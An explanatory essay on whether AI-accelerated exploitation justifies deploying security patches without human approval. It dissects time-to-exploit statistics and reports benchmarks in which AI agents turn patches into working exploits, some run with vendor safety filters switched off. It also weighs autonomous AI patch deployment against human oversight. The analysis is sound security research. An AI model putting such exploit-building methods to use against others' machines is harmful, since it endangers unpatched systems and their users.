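# Faster exploits and the case for deploying security patches without human approval

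## How a security fix reaches a machine, and the argument for removing human approval

Software makers correct their products for years after release. Some of these corrections, called patches, fix a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker can use. The code or procedure the attacker uses to do so is called an exploit. A patch protects a machine only once it is running there. In many companies and public bodies, deployment cannot proceed past a certain point until a person approves the patch. That point is called a human gate.

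The usual reason for requiring human approval is that patches sometimes break things. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes decades of argument over whether to install patches quickly, which leaves attackers less time, or test them longer, which makes an outage less likely. Kevin Jones, security chief of the drug company Bayer, described the customary compromise in Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws*. Companies took seven to ten days to try a patch on a few isolated machines and then install it more widely, because attackers used to need about that long to work out an exploit.

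AI systems that can read a patch and help write an exploit for the flaw it fixes have put that assumption in doubt. Some security companies and commentators now conclude that waiting for a person's approval does more harm than the mistakes it prevents, and that at least some patches should be deployed without it.

### One fix from start to finish

The programming language PHP runs roughly 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. In August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif and at Google Cloud's Wiz found two flaws in PHP, later nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. Most of the dates here come from Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

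People who find a security flaw customarily report it privately first. As Murphy and Stone (2025) describe in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, the finder usually starts by showing the vendor that the flaw exists. The vendor then confirms it, judges its urgency, writes and tests a fix, and releases the patch together with a public notice. The notice is normally an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system (CVE), a catalogue that numbers each flaw, lists the affected versions, briefly describes the problem and rates its severity. The entry usually leaves out any working exploit.

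People make many decisions before a patch is ready, and those decisions can be slow. The PHP Foundation, which looks after the language with one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, admitted in a post-mortem that its team had known of the underlying problem for two years. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, the team was not concerned at first, then debated how to fix the problem without breaking other people's extensions. Changing how customers approve patches would not have shortened this delay.

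The secrecy failed on 20 October, when a user of the forum Hacker News posted some of the details. The fixes came out on the 21st, though accounts differ on whether that was the planned day or one day early. Amazon later found that somebody had tried an exploit on one of its decoy servers on 17 October. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before its patch is public, and an n-day is one that they first exploit afterwards. PHP2Shell is hard to classify because Amazon's researchers could not say whether the attempts they recorded in the hours before the release would have worked on a real server.

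*PHP2Shell*, from the security vendor Hacktron, gives instructions for everyone running PHP. The first step is to find every copy that serves web traffic, including copies inside old internal tools and packaged software images. The next steps are to update PHP, restart every PHP process and check that the new version is answering requests. Souppaya and Scarfone's list for patches in general is longer. Before installation, an organisation ranks the patch against others, schedules it, checks that it is authentic and perhaps tests it. Afterwards, it verifies the result and keeps watching in case someone removes the patch or restores an old backup. Approval usually comes between testing and installation, as do backups, preparations for undoing the change and the wait for a maintenance window.

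In October, much of the delay had other causes. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* recounts that customers on shared hosting had to wait for their provider and that some old versions never got an official fix. Many teams found it hardest to confirm that they were safe after patching, because version numbers were unreliable. Meanwhile, London's Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services took websites offline as a precaution, and Australia's signals agency took down the site that carried its guidance. People in those organisations could make drastic decisions quickly, whatever slowed the patching.

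On 26 October the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added both flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, according to ENTER.CO's *Ataques con agentes de IA*. Many defenders use KEV to choose what to patch first, but PHP2Shell was listed five days after the patch and nine days after the first recorded attempt to exploit it.

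The confirmed harm was small. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* describes widespread attempts but few successes, the clearest being a campaign that took over 24 firewalls. Having to tune the exploit to each target held many attackers back.

### What attackers learn from a patch

Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program. The changed lines tend to lead straight to the flaw, so attackers can use an update as what Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* calls "a guidebook" to every machine that hasn't installed it. The public notice about the flaw narrows the search further. Vendors can hardly withhold it, because customers need the same details to find out whether the flaw affects them.

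Murphy and Stone write that the notice alone historically did not give an attacker enough information, and that many attacks began only after a researcher had published a demonstration exploit. They think this is changing. They cite a researcher who used GPT-4 to analyse the patches for a flaw in Erlang's SSH library and write a demonstration exploit. One of the two authors also exploited several serious flaws within hours, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, the CVE descriptions and the software's public change history. These are anecdotes about skilled people, though the models they used are now old.

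A patch can also reveal flaws that it does not fix. In 2025 Microsoft announced a patch for a vulnerability in SharePoint, its file-sharing software, and within days Chinese state attackers were using a similar flaw that had no patch. Customers who installed the patch immediately were still exposed to the second flaw.

### The argument in numbered premises

The case for taking the person out of the decision has five premises.

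1. Time-to-exploit, the interval from a vulnerability's patch or publication to its first known exploitation, is shrinking.
2. AI is shortening it further.
3. Deployment that waits for human approval cannot be made fast enough.
4. Without the approval, patches would reach the machines in time.
5. The attacks avoided outweigh the control cost: the errors and malicious changes that nobody would catch any longer, and the authority that nobody would exercise.

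Therefore approval should go, at least for some patches.

The first premise depends on records of when exploitation began, but the compilers of those records measure the time to exploitation from different events. One often-quoted source is the Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard that draws on the CISA and VulnCheck lists. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) repeated the dashboard's average but also referred readers to a critique of the data. Evidence for the second premise comes from experiments in which researchers give a model a patch and measure how long it takes to produce an exploit, and from reports of real attacks. In November 2026, for example, Google described an attacker's system that compares software versions and attacks without human involvement.

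Evaluating premise 3 requires a breakdown of time-to-patch, the interval from a patch's release to its installation on the machines that need it. Removing human approval eliminates only the approval delay, the part spent waiting for someone's decision. "Cannot" is also a strong word, since an approval that takes weeks today might take an hour under another procedure. Evaluating premise 4 requires evidence on how many break-ins faster patching would have prevented. The premise fails completely for zero-days and forgotten servers.

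Premise 5, the last one, depends on the history of faulty and malicious updates and on how well AI systems choose when people let them. It also depends on what replaces human approval. In automated deployment, people write rules in advance and updates install according to those rules. In autonomous deployment, an AI system decides what to install, where and when, and may also write the patch. The premise could hold for automated deployment but fail for autonomous deployment.

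The argument also rests on the unstated premise that no other way of gaining the time has fewer drawbacks. One alternative is mitigation, which makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it, for instance by blocking a certain kind of request. A mitigation that holds for three days gives the person that long to decide whether to approve the patch.

### Who argues what

Murphy and Stone come closest to a scholarly statement of the argument's early premises. They describe "trailing-edge" organisations, which are firms with old software, few security staff and slow patching. They argue that these firms have survived partly because attackers had too few skilled people to target them, and that AI removes that shortage and makes exploits available sooner. They count reliance on "human sign-off" among the firms' weaknesses and cite a UK government finding that only 32% of British businesses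 had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

The argument's two historical cases support faster patching better than they support removing human approval. Microsoft had released the relevant patch two months before the WannaCry attack of 2017, which hit hundreds of thousands of computers that had not installed it. The attack shows how harmful delay can be but offers little evidence about what caused the delay. At the credit agency Equifax, in the same year, staff began patching at once and finished within days, but they missed one web application in an old part of the network, and attackers took the records of about 148 million people. In that account, the application went unpatched because the company had lost track of a server, not because anyone was waiting for approval.

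Murphy and Stone do not propose removing human approval either. They warn that careless rollouts cause downtime, and they advise firms to separate the safeguards that matter from those that survive through "bureaucratic inertia". They also want one senior person to have the authority to approve changes, which would shorten the wait for approval.

*Federal vulnerability management is stuck. A patch wave is coming anyway* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary on US agencies, blames the approval chain itself. It argues that the officers who sign off are slow because they lack the data to say yes "without putting their career on the line". This describes approval delay well, but a possible remedy is to give officers better data rather than remove their approval. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream said "Nine hours is faster than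 most patch approval processes even convene", after his team had watched an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after disclosure.

The full conclusion comes mostly from companies that sell patching software. Deepak Kumar, founder and chief executive of Adaptiva, told Enterprise Security Tech that fully autonomous patching is "the only way to secure enterprises at speed and scale". Automox, another seller, complains that human approval cycles "bake latency into the process". Qualys (2026) offers patching with "no manual intervention required" once a team has set up the job. Qualys calls this autonomous, but installing each new update under a standing instruction is automated deployment in the sense above, and Qualys still leaves people to review the patches that need "a second look". All three companies earn money when customers agree with them. Their financial interest doesn't refute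 the argument, but in these statements none of them considers the problems that human approval was catching.

Some versions of the argument still let people intervene. Security Boulevard's *Autonomous Patching Has Arrived and it's the New Cybersecurity Baseline* says that IT teams keep full authority to pause or roll back patches, though they no longer approve them beforehand. That authority is useful only if somebody notices a problem in time. TechFinitive's *When it comes to keeping up with AI-powered updates* goes further, describing an AI system that would build a test environment, try the patch there and then apply it to everything.

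British officials have endorsed automated updates but gone no further. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reported that on 1 May 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a coming "patch wave", and that the agency urged automated updates where possible. Earlier NCSC guidance, quoted by The Stack, favoured updating "ideally automatically" and reminded readers to test updates and consider installing them in phases. Later that month, in Risky Business' *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"* (2026), Whitehouse explained why "patch faster" helps organisations only to a limited extent, and said he wanted fewer systems facing the internet.

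Other sellers accept the shrinking interval but reach different conclusions. Dick O'Brien of Symantec said that organisations "can't patch their way out of AI" and should concentrate on mitigation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*. Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, proposes blocking exploits at the network before the real fix is installed, according to Network World's *Palo Alto Networks at Black Hat*. In *The vulnerability crisis*, James Blake argues for resilience, which his company, Cohesity, sells. Premises 1 and 2 are evidently compatible with several different responses.

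Much of this writing also fails to separate what organisations should do from what they will do. The Security Boulevard article presents a forecast as a recommendation when it says that "the question is no longer whether to adopt autonomous patching". Organisations may well drop approval because they have too many patches to review (Axios reported that Microsoft fixed more than 600 vulnerabilities in a single month of 2026) or because a regulator's deadline leaves no time for it, but they could still be worse off. Andrey Lukashenkov of the vulnerability-data company Vulners raised a similar concern about India's new 12-hour limit for some flaws. He told Infosecurity Magazine that such deadlines conflict with time zones and approval chains in large firms and risk encouraging rushed fixes.

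## What time-to-exploit measures and what the published figures show

According to premise 1, time-to-exploit is shrinking, but published figures for how short it has become differ widely. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, estimates the 2025 mean at −7 days, meaning the average first attack came a week before the patch. The security company Rapid7 (2026) gives a median of 5 days for the same year. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a median of 80 days in VulnCheck's records for the first half of 2026. The newest figure is from the Zero Day Clock dashboard, whose average for 2026 was −23 hours when *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* (Gerlach, 2026) quoted it in August.

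All four could be correct, because the compilers start and stop the clock at different events and summarise the results differently.

| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Kind of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher (Google): −7 days | Release of the patch | First known exploitation | Mean |
| Rapid7: 5 days | Publication of the flaw | Listing in CISA's KEV catalogue | Median |
| Garrity (VulnCheck): 80 days | Publication of the CVE entry | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median |
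| Gerlach (Zero Day Clock): −23 hours | Publication in the US National Vulnerability Database | A date from the CISA or VulnCheck lists | Mean without the top and bottom 5% |

### When the clock starts and stops

The time-to-exploit for PHP2Shell, the pair of PHP flaws from October 2026, depends heavily on the choice of events. It is −4 days from the patch to the first recorded attempt, and +5 days from the patch to the CISA listing. There is no firm figure for the first attack that would have worked, because the earliest attempts might have failed on a real server.

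Mandiant measures from the release of the patch, the natural starting point for someone deciding how long approval may take. VulnCheck measures from the publication date of the CVE entry. In *State of Exploitation 2026*, Garrity (2026) describes that date as a proxy for when defenders often learn of a flaw. It can be a poor proxy because CVE entries do not record when a flaw first became public, as Jericho (2026), who works on the commercial vulnerability database VulnDB, points out in *Zero Day Clock*. One entry numbered 1999 describes a hole in the mail program Sendmail that had been public since 1983.

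A late CVE entry can make an n-day look like a zero-day. Suppose a vendor releases a patch in March, attackers first use the flaw in April and the CVE entry appears in May. Mandiant's method gives about +30 days and a method based on CVE publication gives about −30, although every customer had a month to install the patch. In June 2025 VulnCheck reviewed the records of Shadowserver, a group that monitors attacks on the internet, and issued at least 32 CVE numbers for flaws that attackers were already using. Because exploitation came first, these flaws almost certainly counted as exploited on or before the publication day. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2025* (2025) lists them among the reasons why the share of flaws in that group reached 32.1% in that half-year.

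Choosing when to end the measurement causes as much trouble as choosing when to start it. Some people end it when exploit code appears, but Mandiant knew of no real attacks on 72% of the flaws disclosed in 2023 that had at least one public exploit or demonstration, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Mandiant also found no consistent relation between the date of a public exploit and the date of the first attack.

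CISA's listing date has the opposite fault because it comes after the attack. VulnCheck claims that users learn of exploited flaws from its list an average of 27 days earlier than from CISA's. The company has a product to promote, but CISA's conditions for listing a flaw make some lag inevitable. Even the first known attack is only the earliest one that somebody noticed and reported. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* explains that victims and researchers often give no date for the first attack, or only a month or a quarter.

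### Counting only the flaws that attackers used

These averages cover only exploited flaws, which are a small fraction of the total. The 495 flaws added to VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026 amounted to 1.4% of the CVEs published in the same period. A time-to-exploit of five days therefore describes how quickly attackers exploited the few flaws they used, not how soon the owner of an unpatched machine can expect an attack after each new patch. An organisation that treats every patch as equally urgent will rush to install many that fix flaws nobody was about to exploit.

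Within that small group, a handful of slow cases can raise the mean well above the median. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports that the median time from publication to CISA listing fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, while the mean for the same flaws fell from 61.0 days to 28.5. A company could truthfully say that attackers got faster by 3.5 days, using the median, or by 32.5 days, using the mean. Both figures also depend on how quickly CISA's staff process their evidence, so part of the drop may be due to faster processing at CISA.

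Figures from different editions of Rapid7's work should not be joined into a trend, because the editions almost certainly count different things. Rapid7 (2023) examined 50 notable flaws from 2022 and reported a median time to exploitation of one day. Comparing that with the five days reported for 2025 would suggest that attackers had slowed down. However, the older report says that attackers exploited 56% of its 50 flaws (28) within a week, while the newer report lists only seven exploited high-severity flaws for all of 2022, rising to 146 in 2025.

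### How zero-days pull Google's average below zero

Mandiant has the longest series of time-to-exploit figures. Duo's *Attackers Are Getting Faster at Exploiting Flaws* gives its averages as 63 days in 2018–19, 44 days in 2020 and early 2021, and 32 days in 2021–22. The average fell to five days for 2023 and to −1 day for 2024, a figure quoted in Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation*. The estimate for 2025 is −7 days.

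Mandiant's average is negative because it combines exploitation before the patch is released, counted as a negative number of days, with exploitation afterwards, counted as a positive number. A negative average doesn't show how long an approver may take, because no organisation can install a patch a week before it exists.

Average time-to-exploit can fall because zero-days make up a larger share of exploited flaws, even if attackers exploit n-days no faster. For example, if attackers exploit five zero-days 30 days before the patch and five n-days 20 days after it, the average is (5 × −30 + 5 × 20) / 10, or −5 days. If the next year has seven zero-days and three n-days with the same intervals, the average is (7 × −30 + 3 × 20) / 10, or −15 days. The average has fallen by ten days, but defenders still have 20 days to install a patch for an n-day.

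In 2021–22, the average time-to-exploit fell by 12 days, but Mandiant's researchers thought that n-day timelines "may have grown slightly". They had earlier seen attackers exploit 41% of n-days within weeks of disclosure, and now it took two months to reach 44%. They said the high proportion of zero-days had skewed the overall average, but also that this proportion had barely changed, from 61% to 62%. If so, the average must have fallen because zero-day attacks started further ahead of their patches or because the very slowest n-days were exploited sooner.

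A few unusual cases can also change the average substantially. Seven of the 246 flaws in that study had no patch, so the analysts had to choose an artificial end date for them. They report that the average would have been 20 days instead of 32 without that choice. In a sample of 138 flaws, the size of the 2023 study, a single flaw exploited 690 days after its patch would add five days to a plain average.

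For 2023 Mandiant counted 97 zero-days and 41 n-days. The zero-day share had jumped to 70%, which by itself would have lowered the average time-to-exploit. Flaws in products that the maker no longer supports do not count as zero-days, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a notice on Google's forum. The intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) saw a similar shift in a separate list. Most of the flaws that attackers exploited most often in 2023 had started as zero-days, against fewer than half in 2022 (Schneier, 2024, *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*). CPO Magazine raises the possibility that defenders had simply become better at detecting zero-days.

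Attackers did exploit n-days faster in 2023, though, and this is the best evidence for premise 1. They exploited 12% of the 41 n-days within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. In 2021–22, they exploited 29 of roughly 93 within a month, or 31%. Only two of the 41 took longer than six months, compared with 23 of the roughly 93 in 2021–22.

The acceleration was probably real, although it rests on 41 flaws. Google published the study in October 2024, so a flaw from December 2023 had at most ten months to show up, and later discoveries could still lower the first-month share. But it would take another 33 n-days from 2023, all exploited late, to bring that share back down to 31%. The two previous years together had produced only 23 that took more than six months to be exploited.

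It was also much less dramatic than a fall from 32 days to five. In the year when the average was five days, attackers took more than a week to exploit 71% of the n-days. An approver who treated that average as a deadline would have been wrong about most of the cases in which the patch came first.

The later averages, −1 and −7, are harder to interpret because they can't separate earlier zero-day attacks from faster exploitation of published flaws. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The annual count has stayed between 60 and 100 for years, they say, so a flood of new zero-days can't explain the drop from −1 to −7. Perhaps zero-day attacks started earlier. In 2025, criminals were exploiting Oracle's business software by 9 August, weeks before a patch, and there were suspicious signs from 10 July.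 Charrier and colleagues also noticed several Chinese espionage groups exploiting newly published flaws sooner than they used to, which would be a true n-day acceleration.

Attacks on a zero-day usually continue after the first one. At least two groups exploited Microsoft's SharePoint in 2025 before the patches came out, and three more did so afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The average time-to-exploit counts this flaw only once, as a negative number, although patching would still have helped against the three later groups.

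### Why recent years look fast

Data on flaws from recent years also leave out slow exploitations, because those have not happened yet. If every year brought ten flaws that attackers would eventually exploit, five after 10 days and five after 800 days, a researcher studying the flaws from five years ago would find all ten exploited, after an average of 405 days. Among last year's flaws, the same researcher would find only the five fast exploitations, with an average of 10 days. A plot of these averages by year would show exploitation getting much faster, even though its speed had not changed.

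The Zero Day Clock groups flaws by the year in their CVE number. Its *Methodology* gives a median time-to-exploit of 771 days for 2018, 485 for 2019, 231 for 2020, 68 for both 2021 and 2022, 5.3 for 2023, half a day for 2024 and zero for 2025 and 2026. These values date from an audit on 11 May 2026, when the longest possible interval for a flaw published on the first day of 2025 was 495 days. The 2025 median would therefore be far below 771 days even if attackers had behaved exactly as they did with the 2018 flaws.

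Incomplete data for recent years cannot explain the whole decline. More than two years had passed for late exploitations of 2023 flaws to appear, and the median was still only about five days. The early years are distorted too, because few people recorded exploitation systematically before 2021. VulnCheck dates from that year, and CISA's list began that November (Jericho mistakenly says October 2022). An attack from 2018 may therefore be dated 2021 or later, which makes it look years slower than it was. To fill the gaps for older flaws, the Clock uses the date exploit code became public, which is a different event from exploitation.

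If the Clock used the date CISA's list opened as the exploit date for every old flaw, each successive year would appear about 365 days faster even if attackers' behaviour hadn't changed. The Clock's median falls by 286 days from 2018 to 2019 and by 254 days from 2019 to 2020. A mixture of true dates and late ones could produce drops of that size, but the published table doesn't give the share of late dates.

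Jericho, who likes the idea of the project, makes several of these objections and adds others. One page of the site defined the interval as running from CVE disclosure to confirmed exploitation, and another as running from public disclosure to the availability of an exploit. An older explanation by Zero Day Clock counted to the "first working exploit". Jericho also compared the number of zero-days for 2024, which was 320 on the Clock and 89 in VulnDB. Google's count of 78 is much closer to VulnDB's. The Clock treats any flaw as a zero-day if exploitation was on record by the day of publication, which probably explains much of the difference. Garrity warns that same-day exploitation does not always mean a zero-day, and a late CVE entry creates false zero-days, as in the March-to-May example.

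VulnDB sells the kind of data that Jericho says the Clock lacks, and he concedes that he can hardly prove his suspicion without the project's raw data. Still, the May audit does not resolve his objection. The audit confirmed that the Clock's makers had followed their own rules and that the calculations gave the expected results, but it did not check whether the dates in the source lists were the dates of the first attacks. It also confirmed that a curve fits the yearly values closely, but a curve can fit a steady distortion as well as a steady trend. The forecast of a one-minute average in 2028, which Jericho doubts, would extend any such distortion along with the trend.

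The Clock's figure for the current year has also been unstable. It was 1.6 days when Jericho wrote in March 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance then used the Clock's figure of "under 20 hours" in a briefing on how companies should respond to AI, Help Net Security reported. The figure was 2.4 days in the May audit, when it covered only 44 flaws, and −23 hours by August.

Gerlach, whose company StackHawk sells software-testing tools, grants that unfinished years bias recent values downwards, but argues that the bias "can only pull a number toward zero" and that the minus sign will therefore last. That is true of each individual flaw, since leaving out future attacks cannot make a recorded attack precede disclosure, but leaving them out can make the average negative. Suppose attackers exploit five flaws 10 days before publication and will exploit another five 200 days after it. Four months into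 the year, only the first five count and the average is −10 days. Once the other five attacks have happened, it is +95 days.

### Where "28.3% within 24 hours" comes from

*2025 Q1 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation* (Garrity, 2025) identified 159 vulnerabilities for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first quarter of 2025. Of these, 28.3% were exploited within a day of the CVE's disclosure. *159 CVEs Exploited in Q1 2025* (The Hacker News, 2025) gives the count as 45. Arguments for faster patching often cite the 28.3% as if it were the share of all vulnerabilities exploited within 24 hours of disclosure.

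VulnCheck itself then dropped the qualification. A press release for its list refers to "28% of CVEs", which reads as a share of every published flaw. The news site AlgeriaTech applied the figure to "all disclosed CVEs" and attributed it to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, although VulnCheck had published it the year before. AlgeriaTech's passage also gives the mean time-to-exploit for 2025 as 44 days, which matches Mandiant's average for 2020–21. Google reports −7 days for 2025.

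Leaving out that qualification greatly exaggerates the problem. Between late 2023 and mid-2026, the flaws newly added to VulnCheck's list were equal to between 1.4% and 2.7% of new CVEs. If 28.3% of those flaws were exploited within a day, they made up between 0.4% and 0.8% of all new CVEs. A manager who applies the 28.3% figure to all flaws will think that more than a quarter of patches must be installed within a day, which would make any human approval step look indefensible.

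### VulnCheck's figures for 2026

VulnCheck's half-yearly counts are less affected by the unfinished-year problem because Garrity groups flaws by when evidence of exploitation first appeared. A flaw from 2019 that attackers first use in 2026 counts in 2026, with a time-to-exploit of seven years. Using these counts, he judged the timing in 2025 to be "highly consistent" with 2024.

In the first half of 2026, a smaller share of flaws was exploited on or before the day of CVE publication: 23.43%, down from 28.93% in 2025. Yet the median time to exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80, so the typical flaw was exploited sooner.

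Of every 100 newly exploited flaws in 2025, about 29 were exploited by publication day, another 21 within the next 120 days and the rest later. In the first half of 2026, about 23 were exploited by publication day and another 27 within the next 80 days. The median time to exploitation therefore fell from about 120 days to 80, even though a smaller share of flaws was exploited by publication day. Mandiant's average could rise in such a period because it would respond strongly to a smaller share of zero-days, whereas a median ignores how long before publication the zero-day attacks began.

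The 40-day fall in the median may depend on a small number of flaws. Garrity also grouped flaws by the date of the CVE entry and found that about 200 of those published in the first half of 2026 had reached VulnCheck's list within 31 days, equal to about 40% of the half-year's 495. If the two groupings largely overlap, the median depends on the time-to-exploit values of the next 50 or so flaws, and a couple of dozen of them could shift it by weeks.

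Attackers may still have become quicker, or they may have had younger flaws to choose from. The number of new CVEs rose by 45% over the previous six months, so more of the available flaws were recent, and the median age at first attack could fall even if attackers worked at the same pace. Record-keeping was also changing. Content management systems, the software behind many websites, made up a third of the new entries. Garrity links the growth in exploited CVEs since 2024 to security firms that began assigning CVE numbers to WordPress plugin flaws on a large scale.

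The lower share of early exploitation could also rise as more evidence comes in. VulnCheck first reported 23.6% for 2024 and later found that new evidence had raised it. The same may happen to the 23.43% for 2026, and Garrity cautions that his most recent groups are incomplete.

The number of flaws exploited within 31 days is probably the most useful of these figures for the argument about approval, because most organisations are deciding what to do with a patch during that period. It was 196 in the comparable group for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Later evidence may raise the 2025 count somewhat, but so far the count has hardly changed while the number of published flaws has grown sharply. Attackers therefore exploited a smaller fraction of new flaws within a month. People who approve patches had about as many urgent ones to find as in earlier years, among many more that could wait.

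## How AI turns a published fix into an attack

VulnCheck's count of quickly exploited flaws hardly changed, but over the same period AI systems became far better at the work of turning a patch into an exploit. According to Premise 2, this improvement is shortening the time defenders have.

### What an attacker has to work out

Researchers were trying to automate this work long before language models could help. In 2008 Brumley, Poosankam, Song and colleagues published *Automatic patch-based exploit generation is possible*. But tools that generate exploits have often assumed a particular type of flaw or a computer with some of its defences switched off, according to *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026).

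Comparing the two versions is the easy part when the source code, the text that programmers write, is public. *PoCEvolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from dirty-json, a JavaScript package that reads badly formatted data. Its programmer changed one rule for recognising quoted text and titled the change "(probably) fixed REDOS issues". ReDoS is a type of flaw in which a carefully built piece of text makes a matching rule run almost endlessly. A reader of the fix learns the flaw's location and type, but still has to build text that triggers it. An AI tool that Tran and colleagues tried got this wrong several times. One attempt was too short, and another left out code that the package required.

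Many other updates arrive only as binaries, the compiled files that a computer runs. Compiling removes the names and comments that make source code readable, so the attacker has to reconstruct what the program does. Updates also change much more than the flawed code. The median fix among the 100 selected for *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) touched 1,003 lines in about 30 files.

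After finding the flaw, the attacker looks for an input that makes the program run the faulty code. Often this only crashes the program. To take control of the machine, the attacker must work out what the error lets them read or overwrite, and then get past the defences of modern systems. Wijayadi and colleagues write that the whole job traditionally took a lot of expertise and often days or weeks.

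An AI agent is a language model that runs programs and chooses its next step based on the results. The agents in the recent experiments used comparison and debugging tools that human analysts also use. Between steps, they made the decisions an expert would otherwise make, such as which change to investigate and when to abandon an idea.

### How much the patch helps

CyberBinGym, published in November 2026, is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Each task gives an agent the old and new binaries of a program, without source code or any description of the flaw. The flaws are real and come from 53 open-source projects. The agent must first find an input that triggers the flaw in the old version but not in the new one. It must then break into a running copy of the old version and read a secret file. The researchers checked the logs of successful runs for cheating.

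The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6, triggered the flaw in 88 of the 100 tasks and broke in on 20. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 triggered it in 85 and broke in on six. Kimi Code, running the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3, triggered it in 64 and never broke in.

The researchers ran Codex on 20 of the tasks with and without the new version of the program to see what the patch contributed. Codex triggered 11 flaws and broke in twice without the new version, compared with 18 flaws and five break-ins with it, at a slightly lower cost. The gain in flaws triggered is large. The three extra break-ins could be luck, but the logs are evidence that the patch helped. In 17 of the 26 successful runs by Codex and Claude on the full benchmark, comparing the versions led the agent to the flaw it exploited. In seven others, the comparison influenced the search less directly. Four times,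 Codex decided the patched flaw was too weak to be useful and looked for a better one in the old version.

Giving the agents a description of the flaw made less difference. On 50 tasks, Codex broke in 12 times without a description and 10 times with one, while Kimi broke in one more time with a description than without. If a vendor publishes a patch, keeping the notice vague would probably do little to stop the strongest agents.

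In open-source software, the fix for a flaw often appears before the CVE entry that announces it. Tran and colleagues examined 26,803 flaws whose CVE entries link to a fix on the code-sharing site GitHub. For 97.1% of them, programmers committed the fix before the CVE entry appeared, and the median gap was 18 days. Until the entry appears, customers who rely on it don't know there is a fix to approve.

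Tran and colleagues also measured how well models write demonstration exploits from the fix and the surrounding code. When simply asked, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, succeeded on 19.5% of 190 JavaScript flaws, and the newer Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded on 77.9%. Qwen3.7-Plus reached 85.3% with the researchers' method, which rewrites the instructions after each failure and cost at most 25 cents per flaw on average. Some of the flaws are years old, so the newer model may have seen exploits for them in its training data. A demonstration exploit only has to trigger the flaw in a test, whereas an attack has to work on somebody else's machine.

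### From a crash to control of the machine

The gap between 88 triggered flaws and 20 break-ins suggests that agents struggle most with the last step. ExploitGym, from May 2026, tests only that step. The agent starts with the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. The 898 tasks come from ordinary programs, Chrome's V8 JavaScript engine, and the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system.

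With a two-hour limit and the defences off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 120, and GPT-5.4 exploited 54. No other system exploited more than 15. Some of the tasks may be impossible, because nobody has shown that every flaw in the set is exploitable. When the researchers let Mythos Preview run for six hours instead of two, it was still finding new exploits.

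Wang and colleagues then switched on standard defences and repeated the tasks that each system had solved. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. The drop was steeper in CyberBinGym, where Codex repeated only two of its 20 earlier successes, although some of the failures came from differences in the agent's search or problems delivering the exploit rather than from the defences. Much software already has these defences, so the results without them overstate what an attacker could do to a well-maintained machine.

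Both benchmarks also ran the models under special access programmes, with the vendors' safety filters off. When ExploitGym tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filters back on, the filters stopped 88.2% of runs before the agent had used a single tool, and the remaining runs made no progress towards an exploit.

### Hours and dollars

*Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026), also from November, describes the most realistic of the experiments. Android phones run a modified Linux kernel, and fixes to Linux can be public for months before they reach the phones. The researchers built a system that reads those fixes, identifies the ones that matter on Android, and has an agent write an exploit. They used a publicly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and left Android's normal defences on for the final test.

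The search started with 10,301 Linux flaws disclosed between January 2024 and September 2026. Quick filters removed those that an ordinary app could not reach or that did no damage useful to an attacker, which left 152 candidates. The agent triggered 38 of them and turned 17 into exploits that worked in an independent test. Each exploit gives full control of the phone to an app already installed on it, so the attacker must first get that app onto the phone.

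The successful exploits took a median of 14.3 hours of the agent's working time and $321 in model fees. Shehada and Qian put the cost at $1,692 per working exploit when they included screening and all the failures. Of the 21 runs that failed, 16 hit the spending limit of $1,250, so an attacker with a larger budget might have produced more working exploits. Adapting an exploit to a later version of the same kernel branch cost a median of about $12, and all 17 attempts succeeded. On real Pixel phones, adapted exploits worked in 12 of 14 trials.

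| Experiment | What the agent received | Limit per task | Exploits with defences off | Exploits with defences on | Model cost per exploit, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
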